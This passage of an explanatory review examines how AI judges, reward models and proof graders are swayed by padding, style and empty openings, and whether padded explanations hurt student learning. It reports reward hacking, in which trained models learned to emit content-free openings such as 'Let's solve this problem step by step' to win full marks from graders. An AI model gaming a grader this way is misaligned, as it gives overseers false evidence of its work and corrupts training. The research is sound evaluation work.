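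The judges' average scores were well below the human ones, so they were not simply generous. They took off marks without identifying which working programs deserved it. Wang and colleagues suspect the judges focused on superficial points such as missing comments. The study groups all the flaws together, so a judge might recognize code that never runs and still miss other problems.

AI judges can even push code toward needless complexity. Earlier work by Tong and Zhang found that one judge was sometimes too strict because it demanded unnecessary error handling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that code judges overvalue tidy naming, clean structure and descriptive comments, and underweight faults that appear only when the program runs. This bias favors polish rather than complexity, and is hard to reconcile with the leniency toward random names. Both could occur if judges rely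 on features that are easy to see.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 13 judges and reward models with the choices developers made while using AI tools. They described the differences between answers using criteria such as clarity and error handling, and estimated how much weight developers and judges gave each one. When developers asked a chatbot for code, the judges preferred longer explanations than the developers did.

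The pattern was less simple for the code itself. When an AI tool completed code that a developer was writing, judges gave less weight to clarity than the developers did. In one example, five of eight judges chose a minimal loop, while the developer chose a version that spelled out the starting case. The extra line was useful to someone who had to read the program later. These are correlations from real choices in which many things differed at once, so we can't tell from them whether length or explicitness caused any one decision.

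### Current judges

Newer judges accept far fewer wrong programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) with six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed 1,036 short Python and Java programs, each labeled correct or buggy. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs. They also rejected 10.6% of the supposedly correct ones, but many of those turned out to have real bugs, and correcting the labels lowered the rate of wrong rejections to 3.7%.

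A false positive rate of 1% is far below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 36.5%, although the two studies used different programs and bugs. Farrag didn't add padding, so we don't know whether it would affect these models. If eight unused functions lowered their threshold for passing a program as much as they lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%, and few wrong programs would pass even then.

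The bugs in Farrag's programs may have been easier to find than those developers meet in practice. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code for hardware designs. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real mistakes by code-writing models, but only 9 of 504 artificial ones made by changing a single operation. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug stands out as one visible change, while a model's mistake sits inside code generated to look right. If so, a plausible appearance helps hide errors even when the code contains nothing superfluous.

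Most of the models Mahmud tested were too strict rather than too lenient. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs on the full set of 114 designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs. Long designs with several parts drew the most rejections. Padding, by contrast, made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. But the longer designs were also harder to check, so length alone may not explain the rejections.

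Elaborate-looking code should have the least influence on judges that run it, because an unused function doesn't change a program's output. Wang and colleagues found that a judge with tools, including the ability to run code, was 17% to 21% better at recognizing working programs than one that only read them, but no better at judging quality. Farrag gave judges the results of running the examples in each task, which lowered their acceptance of buggy programs by half a percentage point, from a rate that was already below 1%.

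Farrag also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and was allowed to run programs. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but it ran the program as submitted only once. In 168 of those reviews, it first replaced the submitted program with its own corrected version and ran only that.

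## Do graders mistake elaborate mathematics for correct mathematics?

A mathematical argument either proves its conclusion or doesn't, so elaborate presentation should have little influence on its grade. How much influence it can have depends on what the grader checks. Suppose a student asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The grader could check just the final answer, 5050. It could check each step, such as the claim that 1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Or it could read the whole solution and judge whether it is a proof.

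Appearance doesn't affect the grade for a final answer if a program just compares two numbers. But a correct answer can take many forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or "one half", so developers often use an AI judge, which also reads the rest of the response. When a judge grades individual steps, fluent or technical wording can make a step look sounder than it is. Appearance can mislead a grader most when the grader assesses a whole proof, because nearly every proof omits some steps, and the grader has to decide whether the writer skipped a routine detail or the hard part.

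### Short human solutions and long machine solutions

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. People often skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model that preferred short solutions would therefore score well without checking any mathematics, while one that preferred long solutions would score badly even if it could spot many of the errors.

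Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* to remove this clue. According to *AceMath* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution to each problem, so all the solutions were machine-written. The reward model has to score the correct solution above nine wrong ones, drawn from 14 models. Scores on RewardBench's mathematics section had passed 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH.

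Some of that drop occurs because scoring the correct solution above nine wrong ones is harder than scoring it above one. If a reward model had an independent 87.5% chance of succeeding against each wrong solution, it would succeed against all nine only 30% of the time. The change in rankings is better evidence that style matters. According to the RewardMATH project page, one of the top reward models on RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that had come last on RewardBench. A harder test of the same ability shouldn't reorder models that much. The best model on RewardMATH was a small version of InternLM2, and the 20B version of InternLM2 was almost unaffected by style on RM-Bench's mathematics problems.

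RewardMATH scores also predicted how well a reward model worked as a training signal, while RewardBench scores hardly did. Researchers were still using RewardMATH a year later, for example in *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). GPT-4 wrote every correct solution in the benchmark and a mixture of models wrote the wrong ones, so style may be a clue to which solutions are correct. RewardMATH makes style a less useful guide to correctness, but it doesn't compare plain and elaborate versions of the same mathematics.

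### Grading each step

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) later did this for wordiness. It tested two process reward models, which score every step of a solution in light of the question and the steps before it. Skywork's model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, so its last score is used as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so its lowest score is used instead.

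GPT-4o reworded existing solutions and checked that the mathematics had stayed the same. It also made changes that should lower the score, such as altering the numbers in the question without updating the solution. The table shows the average change in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| More words, same mathematics | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words, same mathematics | −0.01 | −0.04 |
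| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Padding a solution did not help it. In one example pair, both versions make the same mistake, dividing both sides of 8x = 12 by 4 and concluding that x = 3, when x is 1.5. The Skywork model was much worse at noticing an unfounded assumption, though some of these assumptions may have been harmless. One example adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step about remainders, which restricts the argument without necessarily breaking it. The test also covers only wordiness, and either model may react differently to notation or jargon.

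A grader can seem unaffected by style in such a test and still reward it when a model is trained to raise its score. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on the scores of a smaller Skywork grader. The model's average score on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The model never solved more than about 4% of its training problems, so better mathematics doesn't explain the rest of the gain.

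A model trained on the Qwen grader's scores learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The grader gave this answer full marks because it contained no mathematics, and therefore no mathematical errors.

### Credit for an empty opening

Such openings can also fool judges that are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution", and the AI judge kept marking them correct, although its only task was to check whether each response agreed with a reference answer.

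The team then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no solution, so every acceptance was a false positive. Some responses were openings like the one above, and others were just a colon, a full stop or a single blank space. The table shows results for two of the ten, including the opening "Let's solve this problem step by step," on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder high-school problems.

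| Judge | GSM8K, blank | GSM8K, opening | MATH, blank | MATH, opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 53.6% | 29.0% | 42.6% |
| o1 | 17.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.0% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 86.6% | 92.4% | 70.0% |

These rates are alarming, but they mostly don't show that the judges were impressed. The blank space is a useful baseline because it contains nothing that could impress a judge. Compared with the blank, the opening raised acceptance by 7 to 20 points for GPT-4o and o1, which is some evidence that sounding like a solution helps. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3 accepted the blank more often than the opening.

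The judges may instead have given the response too little attention. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own answer with the reference.

Having a judge reason first and take a majority vote over five attempts was unreliable. It lowered the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining the 7B model worked much better. Training it on 160,000 graded responses and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong cut its average false positive rate to 0.1%, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the graded responses,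 since training on those alone lowered the average rate to 1.1%. Adding the opening sentences mainly helped in the worst case, lowering the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Nobody seems to have published a test of these openings on the leading judges of 2026. Length seems to affect such judges less, at least on general questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21 judges it tested. But *Judging the Judges* found that Gemini 2.5 models preferred answers with filler, so the result may depend on the model and on how researchers measure the bias.

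### How often do flawed proofs pass?

AI graders can look very accurate when researchers average their grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on olympiad proofs by 14 models. The models' average grades from the two correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and a tutor or a training run depends on individual grades. The paper still recommends that humans check those.

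*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and AI grades for individual university-level proofs. Five AI models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the results. Seven AI judges graded the same proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a pass, which allowed for small gaps in the exposition. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of them, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%.

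The experts passed 67.7% of all the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. About one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was therefore flawed. That proportion would be higher for a weaker student or on harder problems, because fewer of the submitted proofs would be correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which GPT-5 graded 48 attempts at two hard olympiad problems. All 48 attempts had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 85% of them, but the seven it passed were all wrong.

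AI judges can be too lenient or too strict. In QEDBench, several overrated proofs in combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick by 0.36 on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, who let proofs skip standard steps. The judges seem to have had trouble telling which gaps matter.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines why models judging olympiad proofs pass flawed ones. Sometimes the judge repeats the flawed reasoning and agrees with it. At other times it supplies a missing argument and gives the writer credit for it. For example, a proof might treat only some of the possible cases, and the judge invents a reason why the others don't matter. Both failures appeared in every model examined. Neither requires the proof to look impressive, so a judge that fills gaps would be generous to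 a short, plain proof too.

A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking led most models to accept almost no flawed proofs, but it also made them reject many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and flawed proofs, dropped by as much as 27.3 points. One of the more useful prompts used the models' habit of filling gaps by telling them to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair had taken substantial work.

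Small errors in otherwise professional proofs remain hard to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as imprecise notation and lemmas used without justification, in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Quadratic weighted kappa measures how well graders agree; it penalizes large disagreements most, and is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.76. The best AI grader reached 0.53 when it had only the problem and the solution, and no model reached 0.70 in ordinary use even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. With that help, Gemini 3 Pro still gave about 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.7 too few.

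### Splitting a proof into parts

Research papers are longer than olympiad solutions, and a judge can lose track of what each part depends on. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite proofs as small modules, each containing its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checked each module separately.

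In one flawed olympiad proof, a lemma establishes that a set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. A reader halfway through a long proof can easily confuse the two claims, but the difference is easy to see when the premise is next to the step that uses it.

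On competition proofs, the modular method and an ordinary AI judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts, though the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It found clearly more errors than the judge on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. The rewritten proofs look more formal than the originals, with more headings and explicit assumptions, and this kind of elaboration makes errors easier to find.

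### Does an elaborate style help a wrong proof pass?

The evidence on whole proofs is limited. In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so LaTeX density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such pattern. Even these correlations may have another cause, since stronger solvers might write more formulas, or certain topics might need more notation and also be easier to prove.

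Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some judges reward authoritative-looking structure. This is plausible, but QEDBench has no plain versions of the same flawed proofs for comparison. No study seems to have varied how elaborate whole proofs are while keeping their validity fixed. A direct test would need to present each proof, whether flawed or correct, in both everyday words and dense notation. Eriksson's experiment with a nonsense equation came close to such a test for human readers, but it used abstracts rather than proofs.

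### What makes a proof good?

Mathematicians may strongly prefer one valid proof to another. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the project's expert referees assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness. As at a journal, a referee could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. Referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

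The experts in QEDBench tolerated omitted routine steps but often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof used a powerful theorem to avoid the main difficulty, although they had been instructed to grade general correctness, not adherence to the limits of a particular course. The AI judges were more lenient, even when told to penalize advanced theorems used without derivation. That instruction lowered the average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs only from 0.957 to 0.926. A student who asks for a proof from the definitions could therefore get one that relies on a theorem from a later course, and an AI judge would deduct little for it.

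*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) measured several qualities of proofs separately, including conciseness, freedom from tedious calculation, and how easy the argument is to follow. To measure conciseness, the team had a model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the logic, then compared the lengths. Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Most of these qualities were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. The team compared only correct proofs, because models that failed to solve a problem often wrote wrong proofs that looked elegant, and counting those would have rewarded weak models for style.

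These studies show what expert graders and benchmark designers look for, which may differ from what mathematicians in general value. Petrov and colleagues treat the right level of conciseness as dependent on the reader, since an expert can fill in omitted steps and a novice often can't.

Suppose a student asks why the cube root of 2 is not a fraction. Here is a very short proof:

> If ∛2 = p/q for positive whole numbers p and q, then p³ = q³ + q³, which contradicts Fermat's Last Theorem.

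Fermat's Last Theorem states that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and that the same holds for every higher power. The proof is valid, but the student has to take on trust a theorem that is much harder than the original question. A longer proof needs only even and odd numbers:

> Suppose ∛2 = p/q in lowest terms. Then p³ = 2q³, so p³ is even, and so p is even. Put p = 2r. Then 8r³ = 2q³, so q³ = 4r³, and q is even too. This contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

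A student can follow every step of the longer proof and reuse the idea to show that √2 is not a fraction. The shorter proof doesn't carry over to √2, because two squares can add up to another square, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Here the shorter proof is also the more sophisticated one, so a judge that simply picked the shorter proof would choose the wrong one for this student.

### What a proof checker settles

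With a proof checker such as Lean, the grader no longer judges whether a proof is valid. The writer states the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so confident wording can't make up for a missing case. OpenAI used Lean in August 2026 for its model Astra's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all of which came with Lean certificates, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

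Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines mathematical reasoning with Lean, therefore needs a separate AI judge to decide whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who forgot the word "prime" could write this in Lean:

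```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (large : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

The proof is valid, and its last line just states that 0 + n = n. The famous name doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof, but it could mislead a person who reads the name and not the statement.

Appearance can therefore again influence the judgment of whether the statement is the right one. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested an AI judge on nearly 1,500 formal statements, and the judge correctly decided whether they matched their informal versions 84.5% of the time. It did worse on graduate-level mathematics, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful and was right about only 40 of those 78. But a person checking a long proof this way has to examine only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than checking every step.

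Lean also doesn't check whether anyone can learn from a proof. It would accept formal versions of both proofs about the cube root of 2, though the first would need a formal proof of Fermat's theorem for cubes.

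## Do students learn less from explanations padded with impressive detail?

An explanation can be correct and win high ratings without teaching much. To find out whether padding hinders learning, researchers have to give some students a plain lesson and others a padded one, then test both groups. Education researchers have done this for decades with seductive details, the interesting but irrelevant asides that teachers add to liven up a lesson. Most of the evidence points to some harm, though less than the best-known experiments suggest. It is less clear that dull technical padding does the same harm.

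### The lightning lesson

Much of this research uses a short lesson on how lightning forms, which the psychologists Harp and Mayer made well known in 1997. *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, Heiser and Lonn, 2001) used a version with a 140-second animation and a spoken explanation. In the lesson, warm, moist air rises and forms a cloud whose top freezes. Water droplets and ice collide inside the cloud and build up electrical charge. Negative charge sinks to the bottom and eventually rushes to the ground, and the return stroke makes the flash.

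The 78 participants were college students who knew little about weather. Some heard six extra sentences that were entertaining but irrelevant to the explanation. The researchers also varied whether a written summary of the narration appeared on the screen.

Afterwards the students had six minutes to explain how lightning works, and their *retention* score was the number of key ideas they included, out of eight. They then answered four questions that measured *transfer*, the ability to use an explanation on a new problem. One question was how to make lightning less intense. The lesson didn't cover this, but a student who understood the lesson might suggest removing positive charge from the ground.

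| Version of the lesson | Students | Retention (out of 8) | Transfer (highest score 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation and narration | 22 | 5.41 | 4.59 |
| With on-screen summary | 19 | 4.68 | 3.21 |
| With irrelevant asides | 21 | 4.05 | 3.43 |
| With both | 16 | 3.38 | 2.56 |

Averaged over the versions with and without a summary, the asides lowered retention from 5.07 to 3.76 and transfer from 3.95 to 3.05.

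The summaries also lowered scores, even though they only repeated the speaker's words. In a second experiment, a full transcript on the screen cut transfer scores from 4.64 to 2.75. Mayer and colleagues think students can't read the text and watch the animation at the same time. They expect this problem only when a lesson moves quickly and students can't control the pace, so it may not apply to a written answer that a student can reread.

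### Why would an aside do harm?

The simplest explanation is that the details distract students. Johnston (2002), in *Effects of Seductive and Boring Details on Readers' Comprehension of Explanatory Texts*, timed students as they read about lightning or white dwarf stars one sentence at a time. Students whose text contained seductive details read the surrounding sentences faster than students whose text had no added details (301 versus 362 milliseconds per syllable). They spent about as long on the seductive details as another group spent on dull ones. The interesting material seems to have made students pay less attention to everything else. But the difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance across readers (p = 0.08), and it disappeared in a second experiment in which students expected to recognize sentences instead of recalling the text.

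Another possibility is that asides overload *working memory*, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To understand lightning, a student has to connect the collisions inside the cloud with the charge that sinks to the bottom. An aside between the two may make the student forget the first before reaching the second. *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* describes this in terms of cognitive load theory, which separates the effort needed to understand a topic (intrinsic load) from effort that doesn't help the student understand it (extraneous load).

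The evidence that added details overload students is mixed. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis presented in April 2026, identifies extraneous load as the main link between added details and lower scores. But in *Inconsistent seduction*, Tislar and Steelman (2021) gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics, and students who read seductive details reported no more mental effort than the others. The study measured effort with a single question, which may be too crude to detect overload.

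Asides might also give students the wrong framework for the lesson. A student who hears about people and buildings struck by lightning may think the topic is the damage lightning does, and then try to fit the facts about ice and charge into that. Mayer and colleagues tested this idea by showing 32 students the same six video clips of lightning storms, either before or after the animation. Showing the clips first should have helped more if they raised students' interest in the topic, but done more harm if they suggested the wrong framework. Students who saw the clips first averaged 2.94 on transfer, compared with 4.38 for those who saw them last. Their retention was only slightly lower, at 3.37 compared with 3.81, and that difference could easily be chance.

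The transfer result fits the wrong-framework account, but a minute of storm footage could also have used up some of the students' attention before the explanation began. Johnston argues that these mechanisms can all operate together. An aside that takes up working memory also draws attention away from the main ideas and brings to mind irrelevant knowledge.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers usually compare such experiments with *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

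$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{details}} - \bar{x}_{\text{plain}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad J = 1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}$$

The two averages are the groups' mean test scores, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and N is the total number of students. The factor J is a small correction for the slight overestimate that small samples produce. A negative g means that the details lowered scores. For transfer in the lightning experiment, the difference is −0.90 and the standard deviation is about 1.65, so g is about −0.54. The same calculation for retention gives about −0.89.

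The average across many experiments is smaller. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Sundararajan and Adesope covered 58 studies and more than 7,500 students. The added material included jokes, cat videos and background music as well as text. Tislar and Steelman report a g of −0.37 for studies that measured only retention and −0.41 for studies that measured both retention and transfer. Six results from studies that measured only transfer pointed the other way, but not significantly. Together, the results come to about a third of a standard deviation. The 2026 meta-analysis, with 177 results from 50 studies, gives a g of only −0.16.

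If scores follow a bell curve, an average student taught with seductive details would outscore about 37% of students taught without them by the 2020 estimate, or about 44% by the 2026 estimate. If the details had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The two estimates may differ partly because of how the researchers counted results. The 2020 analysis used little more than one result per study, while the 2026 analysis used between three and four. The 2026 analysis used a multilevel model, which can include several results from a study without treating them as independent. If studies tend to report weaker results alongside their main one, including them all brings the average down. The 2026 analysis also found that the effect's size varied with sample size, language and instructional context. Small studies often report larger effects, so a different mix of studies could change the average too.

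Rey's earlier meta-analysis, from 2012, found that illustrations did much more harm than other additions. The table shows the harm in standard deviations, with larger numbers meaning more harm, and uses figures that Tislar and Steelman report.

| Kind of seductive detail | Harm to retention | Harm to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Illustrations | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.18 |

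Padding in an AI tutor's answer is mostly text. Padding of this kind mainly harms transfer, the ability to apply what was learned to new problems, so a quiz that asks a student to repeat the explanation could miss much of the harm.

The studies behind these averages disagree a lot. Of the 39 studies in Rey's analysis, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it. Many of the texts with seductive details were also much longer than the plain ones, by nearly 40% in one influential early study, so students may have remembered less just because they had more to read.

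### Dull and technical padding

Results for seductive details, such as an interesting but irrelevant story about a lightning strike, may not apply to technical padding in a tutor's answer. An unnecessary ring homomorphism, for example, is dull to most students and at least loosely relevant. Dull material should be less distracting, but it could take up more working memory because it is harder to read.

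Johnston's experiment separates the effect of interesting details from the effect of length. He wrote a plain version of each text, about 640 words long, and made longer versions by adding roughly 270 words of either interesting or dull details. One interesting detail in the lightning text was about launching metal rockets into storm clouds. The dull details included highly technical information, wordy scientific definitions and mundane facts, such as skyscrapers being the tallest objects in cities.

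The 122 students in the analysis recalled about 28% of the plain text's ideas when it had no added details, 24% with dull details and 20% with interesting ones. Dull details seemed to reduce recall about half as much as interesting ones, but the drop from 28% to 24% was statistically reliable only across the ideas in the texts, not across students (p = 0.20).

Tislar and Steelman found no sign of harm from dull details. They added about 460 words to a 987-word lesson and matched the dull and interesting details for length and reading level. Both kinds were harder to read than the lesson. Some students also received a list of learning objectives.

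| Added details | Recall test (out of 10), with objectives | Transfer (out of 5), with objectives | Transfer (out of 5), without objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Dull | 9.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Interesting | 8.8 | 3.4 | No reliable difference from the other groups |

Dull details even improved transfer among students without objectives, though this may be chance, since the study compared many pairs of groups, each with about 20 students. Interesting details did harm only when students had objectives. Tislar and Steelman expected the reverse, because a list of what to learn should help students ignore the rest. Scores on the recall test were close to the maximum, which makes differences hard to detect.

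The dull details in both experiments were mostly extra facts, whereas Mayer and Jackson (2005) tested formulas, which are closer to the notation a tutor might add. For *The Case for Coherence in Scientific Explanations*, they wrote a 653-word booklet about how ocean waves form, travel and disperse. A longer version added 327 words and five illustrations about relevant formulas and calculations. Students who read the longer version did worse on transfer questions, and the same happened when the researchers turned both booklets into narrated animations. Mayer and Jackson suggest that the mathematics distracted students from working out what happens in a wave.

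This is the best evidence that correct, relevant technical material can hurt understanding. But the longer booklet had 50% more words, so length could explain some of the difference, and the formulas might have helped on a different test. In deep water, for example, a wave's speed in meters per second is about 1.25 times the square root of its length in meters, so a wave 100 meters long travels at about 12.5 meters per second. A student needs this formula to predict when the wave will reach the shore, but it is needless complexity for a student who only wants to know how wind creates waves.

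Even relevant elaboration without mathematics doesn't always help. In *Cognitive Load and Working Memory in Multimedia Video Podcasts* (Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 62 university students in Seoul watched a podcast about lightning in English, which was not their first language. The plain version lasted just under four minutes. Other versions added about two minutes of relevant elaboration or two and a half minutes of seductive details. Students who got the seductive details recalled 1.03 standard deviations less than those who saw the plain version, although the gap was no longer significant in an analysis that controlled for working memory. Those who got the elaboration recalled 0.73 standard deviations less, but that gap could be due to chance. Transfer scores did not differ. The groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect, so the study is weak evidence that elaboration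 harms learning, but there was no sign that elaboration helped.

### What the student already knows

Whether a sentence is padding depends on what the student already knows. In the longer proof about the cube root of 2, a beginner may need the sentence explaining that p must be even if p³ is, because the cube of an odd number is odd. The same sentence slows down a student who has seen many such proofs. Education researchers call this general pattern, in which guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as students learn more, the *expertise reversal effect*.

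Students who already know a subject may also be less distracted by irrelevant details, because they can tell which parts of a lesson matter. Tislar and Steelman cite a classroom study in which students with more prior knowledge and more working memory seemed to benefit from seductive details. But many experiments ask students how much they know instead of testing them. Sundararajan (2018), in *Seductive Details*, randomly assigned 169 participants to four versions of a lesson, ranging from no seductive details to the full set. Prior knowledge predicted how much participants learned, regardless of how many of the details they saw. This confirms that prior knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that it protects students from seductive details.

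The lightning experiments excluded students who reported knowing a lot about weather, so their results apply best to beginners, who are also the people most likely to ask a tutor for help.

This is a problem for developers who hire experts to rate a tutor's answers. Experts may be harder to impress, as Eriksson's results suggest, but they read correct notation easily and may not notice how hard it is for a beginner. People tend to overestimate what others know (the "curse of knowledge"), which is a reason to expect this mistake. Expert raters can check whether an answer is right, but they are not well placed to judge whether a fourteen-year-old could learn from it.

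### Do students notice when they are learning?

Students' ratings don't solve this problem, because students can't reliably tell which explanations taught them something. Asher and colleagues found that explanations raised learners' ratings without reliably raising their test scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the opposite error in a newer experiment, where only some students could use AI during a study session. Students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations over the session, and access to AI added roughly a quarter as much again. Yet students with AI did not rate their own knowledge any higher than the others did.

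Some of the gain on the first test might reflect cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to break the rules. But a smaller gain remained a week later, when no student reported breaking the rules and no proctor saw anyone do so. The students had apparently learned more without noticing. Students probably consider how much they think they know when they decide whether an answer helped, though self-assessed knowledge isn't the same as a rating of the tutor.

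Judgments by teachers may be more reliable. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 students at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages in mathematics tutoring chats, and expert tutors revised each draft as needed until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed. Students who received these messages did at least as well on every measure of learning as students who chatted with human tutors.

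The experts' approval is consistent with the students' results here, but the trial couldn't test whether students learned most from the messages that tutors liked best. A tutor could also delete padding before a student saw it, but a student using a chatbot alone has no tutor to do this.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial that compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with ordinary revision for GCSE science exams, which most pupils in England take at about 16. After adjustment, students assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual. This benefit, an effect size (g) of 0.33, was about as large as the harm from seductive details in the 2020 meta-analysis. But 27.7% of the Medly group and 33.2% of the comparison group dropped out before the final test, which could have biased the result in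 either direction.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring, using questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Both kinds of tutor saw a student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second, so they couldn't just teach the answers. The researchers excluded sessions with signs of low effort, such as rapid answers or frequent switching between browser tabs, so the results describe students who were trying. *StudentBench* also compares pairs of study plans that different AI tutors wrote from the same first test. With both the comparisons and the test gains, it is possible to check whether students improve most with the tutor whose plan is preferred.

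These trials show that AI tutors can teach. But the trials compare whole tutors or whole study sessions, so they don't show whether students learn less from a correct explanation when the same tutor adds jargon to it.

### Scoring teaching separately from solving

Most tests of mathematical ability reward a model for reaching the right answer, which is only part of a tutor's job. Suppose a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A strong solver could respond with the correct answer, 5/6, and the general formula for adding a/b and c/d. A good teacher might instead ask a simpler question that lets the student discover the mistake, such as whether the sum can be 2/5 when 2/5 is less than 1/2.

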